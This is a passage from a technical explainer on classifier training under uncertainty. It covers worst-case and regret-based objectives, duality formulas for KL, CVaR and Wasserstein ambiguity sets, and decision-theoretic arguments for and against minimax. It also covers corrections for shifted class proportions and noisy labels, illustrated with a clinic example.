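The randomness of the second distribution adds 0.25 to the risk of any prediction. This aleatoric part makes the second distribution the worst case for both predictions. Minimising worst-case risk therefore leads to a prediction of 0.6, which is slightly better on the second distribution but far worse when the answer is always 0.1. Subtracting each distribution's lowest achievable risk removes the 0.25 from the comparison.

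Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimising worst-case regret does worse than minimising worst-case risk. Suppose one model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions, and another has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. If the lowest reachable risks are 0 and 0.4, the models' worst-case regrets are 0.5 and 0.51. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the first model, although its risk is only 0.01 lower under the first distribution and 0.5 higher under the second. Minimising worst-case risk selects the second model, which they consider arguably the right choice.

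A classifier's regret also depends on which other classifiers are available. Suppose the clinic finds classifier C, which misses no ill patients but raises false alarms on 16% of healthy ones. At a share of 50%, C's error is 8%, so A's worst-case regret rises from 2.5 to 9.5 points. B's stays at 8.75, and C's is 8.95. To minimize worst-case regret, the clinic should now switch from A to B, even though neither has changed and it would not choose C. Adding a classifier never reverses the ranking of A and B under worst-case risk, because each classifier's worst-case risk depends on that classifier alone.

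Other objectives minimise one quantity while capping another. In the last row of the table, a cap of 16% on worst-case error leaves only B, and a cap of 14% would leave no options. The *Neyman–Pearson* form caps one class's error instead. In *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott describe the user setting the highest tolerable rate of false alarms and the algorithm minimising missed cases within that limit. A limit of 10% on false alarms would leave the clinic with A, while a limit of 20% on missed illness would leave it with B. Neither limit depends on the share of ill patients, so the clinic does not need to know it.

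Davenport and colleagues point out that minimising the larger of the two class-conditional errors is in a sense also a Neyman–Pearson problem, with the limit chosen so that the two errors are equal. Agarwal and Zhang describe a formulation that caps regret, rather than error, on each of several sources while minimising average risk on the pooled training data. A cap suits a clinic that can say what error it would find unacceptable but has no reason to give up average performance to push the worst case further below that level.

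If the costs of the two mistakes are also in doubt, they need separate treatment, even though costs and proportions multiply each other in the formula for expected loss. Wang and Tang (2012) explain in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* that proportions sum to 1, so a larger share for one class means a smaller share for the other, but both costs can rise together. A clinic can therefore ignore any pair of costs if another possible pair is at least as high in both entries. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed illness costs between 2 and 5, the worst case is always 5, and ordinary training with that cost is enough. When several pairs remain, Wang and Tang prove under mild assumptions that the minimax classifier is either the best classifier for a single pair or the minimax classifier for just two of them.

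### Computing the worst case

A ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find the worst one by checking each. Duality replaces that search with a search over one or two numbers.

For the KL ball, let L be the loss of a fixed classifier on a random example from P̂, and let E without a subscript be the average under P̂. Take any λ > 0 and define the *tilted* distribution Q_λ by multiplying the probability of each example by exp(L/λ) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The definition of the KL divergence then gives, for any Q with a finite divergence from P̂,

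KL(Q, Q_λ) = KL(Q, P̂) − E_Q[L]/λ + log E[exp(L/λ)].

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[L] = λ·KL(Q, P̂) + λ·log E[exp(L/λ)] − λ·KL(Q, Q_λ).

Inside the ball, KL(Q, P̂) is at most r. The last divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it can only raise the right-hand side. Every distribution in the ball therefore satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ λr + λ·log E[exp(L/λ)].

This holds for every λ, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is also an upper bound. The bound is exact when some tilted distribution lies on the edge of the ball, with KL(Q_λ, P̂) = r, because Q = Q_λ then turns the inequality into an equality. The worst-case risk is therefore

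inf over λ > 0 of λr + λ·log E[exp(L/λ)].

A smaller λ shifts more probability to examples with high losses. If r is large enough for the ball to contain a distribution that puts all its probability on the examples with the highest loss, the infimum equals that loss, and the expression approaches it as λ goes to zero.

Kuhn and colleagues derive a general formula for the *φ-divergences*, a family of distances that includes KL and total variation. The KL result is a special case of this formula. In economics, *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) also uses exponential tilting to describe the worst-case beliefs of someone who must give something up to get information.

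*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the worst fraction α of cases. It is also a worst-case risk, over every distribution that multiplies the probability of any example by at most 1/α. To derive its dual, let w be the multiplier for each example, so that w lies between 0 and 1/α and E[w] = 1. For any number τ,

E[wL] = τ + E[w(L − τ)] ≤ τ + (1/α)·E[max(L − τ, 0)].

The two sides are equal if w is 1/α for losses above τ and 0 for losses below it. Such weights average 1 when τ is the cut-off for the worst fraction α, with any examples exactly at the cut-off taking the weight that is left. Hence

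CVaR = inf over τ of τ + (1/α)·E[max(L − τ, 0)].

Suppose ten training examples have losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and, for the other seven, 0.1 each. Their mean is 0.52. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, 2. The formula gives the same answer at τ = 1, since 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. A KL ball of radius 0.837 has nearly the same worst-case risk, 2.01, but a different worst-case distribution. It puts 62% of the probability on the example with a loss of 3 and 8% on the one with a loss of 1, whereas the CVaR's worst-case distribution puts 50% on each.

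CVaR also applies when a fraction ε of the training records are junk. No example's probability under the clean distribution can exceed 1/(1 − ε) times its training probability, so the classifier's risk under the clean distribution is at most the CVaR at α = 1 − ε. The CVaR at level α also bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, but this bound can be loose. If 10% of patients are ill, A's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 75%, while its error on the ill is 30%, because the worst 10% of cases include all of A's mistakes, many of them on healthy patients.

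The worst-case risk for a Wasserstein ball has the dual

inf over λ ≥ 0 of λr + E[sup over z of (loss(z) − λ·distance(z, ẑ))],

where ẑ is a training example and z is any example that might replace it. For each ẑ, the inner search looks for a replacement with a higher loss, but charges λ for each unit of distance. If the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance, the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus rK. Robust training then resembles ordinary training with a penalty on classifiers whose loss changes sharply between similar inputs. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models.

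### The wrong ball gives the wrong protection

We can compare the sets directly with these formulas. Suppose 10% of patients in the reference population are ill, and each set is just large enough to include a population in which 50% are ill but illness looks the same as before.

| Ambiguity set | Size needed | Worst error of A | Worst error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on the share of ill patients | Up to 50% | 17.5% | 15% |
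| CVaR set | α = 0.2 | 37.5% | 75% |
| KL ball | r = 0.511 | 44.6% | 59.1% |
| Total variation ball | r = 0.4 | 47.5% | 55% |
| Huber contamination | ε = 0.444 | 48.6% | 52.8% |

Only the interval leads to B. The other sets contain the same 50% population, but they also contain many populations in which A and B make more mistakes within each class. In the worst distribution in the KL ball, for example, each of A's mistakes has about ten times the weight of a correct prediction, whether the patient is ill or healthy.

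For these four broader sets, the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error in the reference population, and rises with it until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Minimising the worst-case error therefore favours the classifier with the lower ordinary error, which here is A. The clinic would report a much higher error but choose the same classifier as if it had ignored the problem. Training usually minimises a graded loss instead of 0-1 loss, and then the rankings can differ, but there is still no reason for them to differ in the way that a change in class proportions requires.

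The remedy is to apply the ball only to the part of the distribution that is in doubt. If P(x | y) is fixed and only the class proportions can vary within a KL ball of radius 0.511, at most 50% of patients can be ill. A's worst error is again 17.5%, and the clinic chooses B. The KL dual still applies, with the two class-conditional errors replacing the individual losses. Restricting the ball in this way protects only against label shift, so it would not have helped at Emory.

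### Why prepare for the worst?

Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistics and set out a general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical problem as a game in which Nature chooses the distribution and the statistician chooses a decision rule. He thought it reasonable to choose the rule with the lowest worst-case risk when no probability distribution over Nature's choices exists or the statistician does not know it.

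But the share of patients who are ill isn't chosen to make the clinic fail, and preparing for the worst share can mean more errors at other shares. Consider a classifier D that never errs on healthy patients and misses 30.2% of ill ones. Its error is 15.1% when half of patients are ill and 1.5% when 5% are. D is better than B for every share up to 49.6%, but the worst-case rule favours B because D's worst-case error is 0.1 points higher. Leonard Savage found this rule too pessimistic and, in a 1951 review of Wald's work, proposed minimising worst-case regret instead. That favours D, whose error exceeds B's by at most 0.1 points, while B's exceeds D's by as much as 13.5 points.

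Another defence of the worst-case rule is based on how people choose. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another contains 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on blue. Preferring it for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the second urn, and preferring it for blue implies the same of blue. The two chances must sum to 1, so no single probability can explain both preferences. A set of probabilities can explain them if people judge each bet by its worst case. If the share of red balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, the worst-case chance of winning is 40% for either colour, less than the 50% offered by the first urn.

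Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this explanation into a theorem in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*. They assumed that a person can rank all options consistently, that small changes do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that an option with a better result in every possible state is better overall. They also assumed that the person is not indifferent between all options. Their two distinctive axioms concern mixtures, such as tossing a coin to decide which of two options to take.

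- *Certainty independence*: mixing two options in the same proportion with a third option does not change their order, provided that the third has the same value in every state. Standard expected-utility theory requires this for every third option.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's second urn shows the appeal of uncertainty aversion. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour removes the ambiguity, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. With loss in place of utility, this means ranking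 options by their highest expected loss, which is what DRO minimises.

The theorem gives only limited support for DRO, because it shows that such a person acts as if guided by some set but not which set anyone should use. Nothing in the axioms makes the range from 5% to 50%, or a KL ball of some radius, the right one for the clinic. Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychological and neurological evidence that people, and even rhesus macaques, avoid ambiguous bets. This evidence shows that the attitude is common, but not that a hospital should adopt it.

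A parallel argument from finance does not depend on attitudes to ambiguity. Artzner and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. Adding a guaranteed loss should raise the measure by the same amount, doubling every loss should double it, and a position that never loses more than another should not be riskier. The risk of a combined position should also not exceed the sum of the separate risks. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, with a further technical condition, every measure with these properties is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. CVaR is one such measure.

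Bayesians would average over ignorance too. On their view, someone who knows nothing to distinguish red from blue should give each a probability of one half and be indifferent between Ellsberg's urns. Avoiding the second urn can also lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a person who always considers the worst case holds a ticket that wins if a fair coin lands heads and the ball from the second urn is red, or if it lands tails and the ball is blue. The ticket has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the person would not swap it for a known 45% chance. But once the coin lands, the ticket is a bet on a single colour, with a worst-case chance of 40%, and the person would swap. The coin toss gives no information about the urn, and the person knows beforehand that they will swap whichever way it lands, even though swapping looks like a mistake now.

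A defender of the worst-case rule can answer that people should make a plan and keep to it. A clinic does roughly this when it trains a classifier and fixes the threshold before seeing any patients. The answer is less convincing if the clinic intends to retrain whenever new data arrive.

Averaging requires someone to choose the weights, and even equal weights give different results on different scales. If the clinic treats all shares of illness in the range as equally likely, the average share is 27.5%. If it treats all odds as equally likely, the average share is 32.2%, and if it treats all logarithms of the odds as equally likely, it is 21.8%. A is the better choice in each case, because all three averages are below the 40% at which A and B are equally good. With a range nearer to 40%, the arbitrary choice of scale could determine whether A or B is chosen. The worst case over an interval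 does not depend on the scale, but it depends heavily on the endpoints. Lowering the upper limit from 50% to 39% would switch the worst-case choice from B to A.

The strength of the Bayesian reply depends partly on where the second-order distribution comes from. A company that sells one classifier to hundreds of hospitals could measure the share of ill patients at a sample of them and estimate the distribution of that share across hospitals. The average risk would then predict the classifier's overall error rate. A single hospital with no such survey has only its own unknown share. If that share is 50%, A's error rate there will be 17.5%, not the 11.9% average.

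## How is training corrected when class proportions and noise rates are known?

Suppose the clinic has no epistemic uncertainty about class proportions or noise rates. It knows that 30% of its patients are ill, compared with 10% at the hospital that supplied the training data, and an audit has shown how often clerks record each class wrongly. Correcting the classifier is then mostly arithmetic. Clinics rarely have exact figures, but the methods for unknown proportions and noise rates build on the same formulas, with an estimate or a range in place of each known number.

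### New class proportions

Write π(y) for the share of class y. Under label shift, P(x | y) is the same in both populations, so applying Bayes' rule to each and dividing gives

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] · [P_old(x) / P_new(x)].

To correct a prediction for new class proportions, we multiply each class's old probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to 30%, and the classifier gives one patient a 30% chance of illness. The ill class gets 0.30 × 30/10 = 0.90 and the healthy class gets 0.70 × 70/90 ≈ 0.54. Rescaling raises the patient's chance of illness to 62.5%.

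Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* gives case-control studies as an example of training data with the wrong class proportions. Researchers in these studies recruit ill and healthy people separately, often in equal numbers. If a classifier trained on equal numbers gives someone a 90% chance of illness, the correct figure in a population where 10% are ill is 50%.

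For a two-class classifier, the correction adds the same constant to the log odds of every score, so the classifier still ranks patients in the same order. Only the threshold moves. In the first example, any patient with an old score above 21% now counts as ill. Adding this constant is called logit adjustment, and some minimax methods do it during training.

The formula assumes that the old scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 30%, but only 20% of patients with that score were ill at the old hospital. The correct figure at the clinic is 49%, but the formula still gives 62%. The error grows from 10 points to 13, and the estimate is now above 50% when the correct figure is below it.

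The alternative is to retrain with a weight of π_new(y)/π_old(y) on each example's loss, here 3 for ill patients and 7/9 for healthy ones. The average weighted loss in the old population is

Σ π_old(y) · [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] · E[loss | y] = Σ π_new(y) · E[loss | y],

which is the ordinary risk in the new population. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighted training and the posterior correction therefore lead to the same probabilities.

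With less data or a simpler model, weighted training and posterior correction can give different results. A straight decision boundary can't fit every region well. Weighted training makes it fit best where accuracy matters most for the new population, whereas posterior correction can only shift a boundary that suited the old one. But weighting triples the influence of any peculiarities in the few ill patients, and the clinic has to retrain whenever the proportions change. If a network can fit every training label perfectly, its loss is close to zero whatever the class weights, so the weights may have little effect on the final classifier.

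A third option is to change the training set. With 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, keeping a random 233 of the healthy ones produces a set in which 30% are ill, but discards 667 good records. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem on how to rebalance a two-class training set when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. It then argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce.

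### Three models of label noise

Wrong labels are harder to correct, and the method depends on what determines the chance of an error.

- In *symmetric* noise, every class has the same noise rate η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.
- In *class-dependent* noise, the rates depend on the true class, and a transition matrix T describes them completely.
- In *input-dependent* noise, the rates also depend on the input, so each x has its own matrix T(x).

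The faulty clinic records have class-dependent noise, since clerks miss a share m = 20% of ill patients and mark a share f = 5% of healthy ones as ill. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call the class-dependent model an approximation. They think it suits categories such as dog breeds, which non-experts may confuse regardless of the picture.

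### Why symmetric flips leave the best classifier unchanged

Take a classifier with error rate R on the true labels of two classes, and let clerks flip each label with probability η. The classifier disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Its error on the recorded labels is therefore

R_noisy = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = (1 − 2η)R + η.

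With a true error of 10% and η = 0.2, the noisy error is 26%. As long as η is below one half, a lower true error means a lower noisy error. So in any family of classifiers, the one with the lowest error on the recorded labels also has the lowest error on the true ones. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) reaches the same conclusion from the opposite direction, by showing that correcting 0-1 loss for symmetric noise only rescales and shifts it.

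The noise makes good classifiers harder to identify. Where 10% of patients are ill, classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison have errors of 7.5% and 15%. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, their measured errors are 24.5% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.5. At η = 0.4 the gap is only 1.5 points, which a small sample could easily hide.

The formula fails if the chance of a flip depends on the input. Suppose half of a set of images are blurred and have 40% of their labels flipped, while the sharp half have perfect labels. One classifier misclassifies 16% of the blurred images and 4% of the sharp ones, an average of 10%. Another misclassifies 6% of the blurred images and 10% of the sharp ones, an average of 8%. On the recorded labels, the first has an error of 23.6% and the second 25.6%, so the worse classifier looks better. This happens because the noise gives the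 blurred images only a fifth as much influence on the comparison as the sharp ones. A classifier that picked the more probable true class for every input would still have the lowest error on the recorded labels, because each flip rate is below one half, but the algorithm may not have such a classifier available.

### Losses that keep this property

Training algorithms rarely minimise 0-1 loss directly, because it changes in jumps and gives them no direction in which to improve. They usually minimise *cross-entropy*, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The formula for noisy error carries over to a graded loss if the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that its values for all K possible labels of an input add up to a constant C, whatever the model predicts. The wrong labels then have a total loss of C − ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on the true label, and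 the average loss under symmetric noise is

(1 − η)ℓ + [η/(K − 1)](C − ℓ) = [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]ℓ + ηC/(K − 1).

The factor multiplying ℓ is positive when η < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the best model in any family therefore stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong.

*Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (Wilton and Ye, 2023) lists 0-1 loss and *mean absolute error* as symmetric, but not squared error or cross-entropy. Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which gives 2(1 − p), where p is the probability predicted for the labeled class. Under class-dependent noise, a symmetric loss needs further conditions to be robust. One is that some classifier has zero risk on the true labels, which is impossible if an ill patient and a healthy one can have the same X-ray.

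Training with symmetric losses can also be slow. Let p be the probability the model gives to an example's label. When p is 1%, a small rise in p reduces cross-entropy a hundred times as fast as when p is near 100%. Cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to the labels the model finds least plausible, some of which belong to difficult cases and some of which are wrong. Mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, has the same slope at every p, so it gives wrong labels no extra weight, but the model also learns difficult cases slowly. Wilton and Ye describe a compromise, the loss (1 − p^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. At q = ½, a label with a probability of 1% gets about ten times the weight of one near 100%.

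### Four examples that defeat convex boosting

A loss without this symmetry can fail badly, even with symmetric noise and unlimited data. *Boosting* builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, and many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global one. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, consider convex losses that never increase, and approach zero, as the vote for the correct label gets stronger. For every such loss and every noise rate between zero and one half, they construct four examples, all of which boosting classifies correctly when trained without noise and two of which it misclassifies when trained with noise.

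There are four examples, each with two coordinates and the true label +1. One lies at (1, 0), two lie at (γ, −γ) and one lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The classifier is the sign of a·x₁ + b·x₂, so setting a = 1 and b = 0 classifies every example correctly.

Now suppose clerks flip 20% of the labels, γ = 0.02, and the classifier is trained with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The ideal score for each example is 1.39, which corresponds to the 80% chance that its recorded label is +1. Using the first coordinate alone, the three examples near the origin would need a = 69 to reach that score. But the example at (1, 0) would then also score 69, and every flipped copy of it would have a loss of about 69. The average loss is instead lowest at about a = 1.5 and b = 6.8. The large b gives the example at (γ, 5γ) a predicted 67% chance of a +1 label, but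 it lowers the chance for the two examples at (γ, −γ) to 47%, so the classifier gets both wrong.

Long and Servedio prove that neither stopping the algorithm early nor limiting the total of the weights helps. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reply that the failure comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, not from the loss or the algorithm. The example partly supports them, because a model that could score each location separately would give every example 80% and make no mistakes. But minimizing 0-1 loss yields a perfect classifier even within the linear family, so the failure needs both a restricted family and a loss that is not symmetric. The result therefore still matters to anyone who has to use a simple model.

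The theorem also leaves out one convex loss, the *unhinged* loss 1 − z, where z is the score times the label. This loss is symmetric, but it falls below zero without limit instead of approaching zero. When Patrini and colleagues used it to train deep networks, training either did not converge or converged to very poor solutions until they added a layer that bounded the outputs.

### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

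Symmetric losses, such as absolute error, can protect a classifier's decisions from label noise, but they don't preserve its probabilities. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain X-ray are ill. If a model gives them a chance p of illness, its average absolute error is 2[0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p], which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained to minimize this error will therefore assign p = 1 to these patients and to any others whose chance of illness is above one half.

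Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that symmetric losses do not guarantee *calibration*, which requires that, among patients given a 70% chance of illness, 70% are ill. Cross-entropy on noisy labels also gives the wrong probabilities, but a known noise rate can be used to correct them. With 20% symmetric flips, the model learns to report 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62% when the true probability is 70%, and reversing the formula recovers the 70%. If a symmetric loss leads the model to report 100% instead, the 70% cannot be recovered. The posterior correction for class proportions also fails in that case, because it leaves 100% unchanged at any prevalence.

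Olmin and Lindsten also argue that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a symmetric loss to cross-entropy. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the noisy probabilities exactly, both lead to the same decisions under symmetric noise. This remains true when the flip rate varies with the input, as long as a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. The boosting example shows that an asymmetric loss can lead to much worse decisions when the model is restricted.

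Olmin and Lindsten also tested whether a symmetric loss stops a network from memorising wrong labels. They trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after replacing up to half the labels. With cross-entropy, the networks eventually fitted nearly every training label, right or wrong, while their accuracy on clean test images fell. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high. But when they started from the weights that cross-entropy had produced, networks trained with mean absolute error also overfitted, and reached a lower training loss than they had from random weights. The networks that seemed robust had therefore got stuck before reaching the minimum. Since the theory of symmetric losses concerns the minimum, it does not explain why those networks did well.

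### Correcting for unequal noise rates

When the noise rates differ between classes, the recorded labels favour the wrong classifier even with 0-1 loss. If a patient's true chance of illness is c, the chance that the record says "ill" is

(1 − m)c + f(1 − c) = f + (1 − m − f)c.

With m = 20% and f = 5%, the recorded chance exceeds 50% only when c exceeds 60%. The best classifier for the records therefore misses every patient whose true chance is between 50% and 60%.

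Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, offer two remedies, and both require m + f to be below 1. One is to move the threshold. A true chance of 50% corresponds to a recorded chance of 42.5%, and a weighted loss can build this threshold into training. If missing a recorded illness costs 0.575 and raising an alarm about a recorded healthy patient costs 0.425, then calling a patient healthy is worse than calling them ill by

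0.575(0.05 + 0.75c) − 0.425(0.95 − 0.75c) = 0.75(c − 0.5).

On true labels with equal costs, the difference is c − (1 − c) = 2(c − 0.5). The weighted noisy risk is therefore 0.375 times the true error plus a constant, so it ranks all classifiers correctly. Natarajan and colleagues point out that the weight is a single number, so someone who does not know the rates can tune it on held-out data.

Their other remedy replaces the loss with one that is right on average. Let ℓ(ill) and ℓ(healthy) be a prediction's loss under each true label, and look for new losses ℓ̃ to charge against the recorded labels. They must satisfy

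(1 − m)·ℓ̃(ill) + m·ℓ̃(healthy) = ℓ(ill)

(1 − f)·ℓ̃(healthy) + f·ℓ̃(ill) = ℓ(healthy).

Solving the two equations gives

ℓ̃(ill) = [(1 − f)·ℓ(ill) − m·ℓ(healthy)] / (1 − m − f)

ℓ̃(healthy) = [(1 − m)·ℓ(healthy) − f·ℓ(ill)] / (1 − m − f).

For 0-1 loss and a prediction of "ill", the corrected loss is −0.27 if the patient is recorded as ill and 1.07 if the patient is recorded as healthy. The average loss for a truly ill patient is then 0.8 × (−0.27) + 0.2 × 1.07 = 0, as it should be for a correct prediction. For a truly healthy patient, the average loss is 1.

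The corrected loss varies more than the original, so its average over a sample is less precise. In the bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the model-complexity term is multiplied by (1 + |m − f|)/(1 − m − f). This factor is about 1.5 for the clinic, but it would be 5 if 40% of the labels in each class were flipped. For linear classifiers, the term shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a factor of 5 would take about 25 times as many examples.

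Subtracting one loss from another can also destroy convexity. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels, as the logistic and squared losses do. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, does not meet this condition, but the weighted remedy works with it.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues extended the unbiased loss to many classes. Their *backward correction* lists a prediction's loss under each possible label and multiplies the list by the inverse of T. For two classes, this gives the pair of formulas above. Their *forward correction* changes the prediction instead of the loss. It uses T to convert the model's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the recorded labels, then compares those with the records. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of illness,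 the chance that the record says "ill" is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 57.5%, and the loss for a recorded illness is −log 0.575.

The table shows the losses under the clinic's noise rates.

| Predicted chance of illness | Record says | Cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ill | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Healthy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 99% | Ill | 0.01 | −1.22 | 0.23 |
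| 99% | Healthy | 4.61 | 4.91 | 1.57 |
| 99.99% | Ill | 0.00 | −2.46 | 0.22 |
| 99.99% | Healthy | 9.21 | 9.82 | 1.61 |

Backward correction has the stronger guarantee in theory, because it gives the right average loss for every fixed model. Forward correction only guarantees the same best model as clean labels, provided that the model is flexible enough and that true probabilities minimise the loss, as they do for cross-entropy. But the backward loss has no lower limit, so a network that memorises the records can push it towards minus infinity by becoming ever more certain of each recorded label. The forward loss is never negative, and here it is never more than 3.0 on a single wrong record.

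### What the early experiments found

Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected logistic loss and the weighted loss on six small benchmark data sets. They tuned the noise rates or weights on noisy data instead of supplying the true values. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, the corrected loss reached 83% accuracy on a heart-disease set. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 57%, barely above the 56% achieved by always predicting the larger class. On two other sets at 40%, breast cancer and German credit, it was less accurate than always predicting the larger class. The correction is unbiased at any noise rate, but a few hundred cases are too few for it to work well when 40% of the labels are wrong.

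Patrini and colleagues used larger data sets and deep networks. The table shows test accuracy with a known matrix and heavy class-dependent noise. IMDB is a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

| Training | MNIST | IMDB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no added noise | 97.9% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy, noisy labels | 53.0% | 58.1% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
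| Unhinged loss, noisy labels | 71.2% | 72.9% | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| Backward correction | 93.0% | 82.1% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward correction | 97.3% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 68.4% |

In the image sets, 60% of the examples in each affected class had the label of one similar class. In CIFAR-10, for example, most cats were labelled "dog" and most dogs were labelled "cat". A method that predicts the most common label will misclassify these animals however much data it has. The flips affected five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which helps to explain why ordinary training had an accuracy of little more than 50%. Forward correction could recover because T encoded the fact that images labelled "dog" were usually cats.

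The conditions were favourable because the experimenters had made the noise and knew T exactly. With milder noise, the corrections mattered much less. When 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, the same network scored 86.6% with ordinary training, 87.7% with forward correction and 83.0% with backward correction. Patrini and colleagues ran each CIFAR experiment only once, so a difference of one point may be due to chance.

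They also trained on Clothing1M, which has a million clothing pictures with naturally noisy labels. They calculated T from 50,000 pictures that had both a noisy label and a checked one. Ordinary training on the million noisy labels scored 68.9%, backward correction 69.1% and forward correction 69.8%. Ordinary training on just the 50,000 checked labels scored 75.2%. A network trained with forward correction and then retrained on the checked labels reached 80.4%, but they did not compare it with a network retrained the same way without the correction. On this real noise, correcting with an average matrix improved the score by about one point at most, while training directly on the checked labels improved it by more than six.

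These results are from 2016 and earlier, and the networks are small by current standards. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) still describes the two corrections as the baseline for learning with noisy labels.

### When the noise depends on the input

The gain on Clothing1M may be small because a single matrix cannot describe noise that varies from picture to picture. The algebra extends easily to such noise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) uses a separate matrix T(x) for each input, and the corrected loss is still right on average.

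Using one average matrix instead can overcorrect for some images and undercorrect for others. In the earlier example, 40% of labels on blurred images are wrong and none on sharp ones, so the average flip rate is 20%. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of belonging to a class. If it is sharp, the chance that its recorded label is that class is also 90%, and the average correction gives (0.90 − 0.20)/0.60 = 117%, an impossible probability. If it is blurred, that chance is 58%, and the same formula gives 63%, still far below 90%. An exact correction needs the noise rate for each kind of image, which an audit that reports a single rate per class does not provide.

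### Correcting both at once

The old hospital's records have the wrong proportions as well as faulty labels. The clinic that opened this section should correct the labels first, because the posterior correction assumes that each class looks the same in both populations, which is not true of recorded classes. The mix of patients recorded as ill changes with the prevalence. Of the old hospital's patients recorded as ill, 64% really were ill, but the figure would be 87% if 30% of patients were ill and clerks made mistakes at the same rates.

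Suppose a model trained on the old records gives a patient a 30% chance of a recorded illness. Correcting for label noise gives (0.30 − 0.05)/0.75 = 33% as the true chance at the old hospital. Adjusting for a prevalence of 30% instead of 10% then raises this to 66%. If the clinic made these corrections in the reverse order, it would get 64%. The difference is small here, but more data would not remove it.

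## Can class proportions and noise rates be estimated from data?

The corrections in the last section need figures that clinics rarely have. A clinic can often estimate its class proportions from new patients who have not yet been diagnosed, if illness still looks the same as before. Noise rates are harder to estimate because, as the blood-test example showed, a clinic cannot work them out from its records without an assumption about the patients or some checked labels.

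### Counting the flags

Suppose classifier A flags 15% of a new clinic's patients as ill. A flags 70% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and under label shift these rates stay the same. If a share p of the new patients are ill, then

0.15 = 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p),

so p = 0.10/0.65, or about 15.4%. The flagged share is close to p here only because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. If half the patients were ill, A would flag 37.5%, and the same equation would turn 37.5% back into 50%.

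With more classes, there is one such equation for each class. The rates form a *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier assigns an example of class j to class i. If μ lists the share of new examples assigned to each class and π lists the unknown class proportions, then μ = Cπ, and inverting the matrix gives π = C⁻¹μ. Lipton and colleagues, who trace the idea to a 1966 epidemiology paper, prove that the estimate converges to the true proportions as both samples grow. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but three conditions must hold:

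- the distribution of inputs within each class is the same in both populations;
- every class in the new population also occurs in the training data;
- C is invertible.

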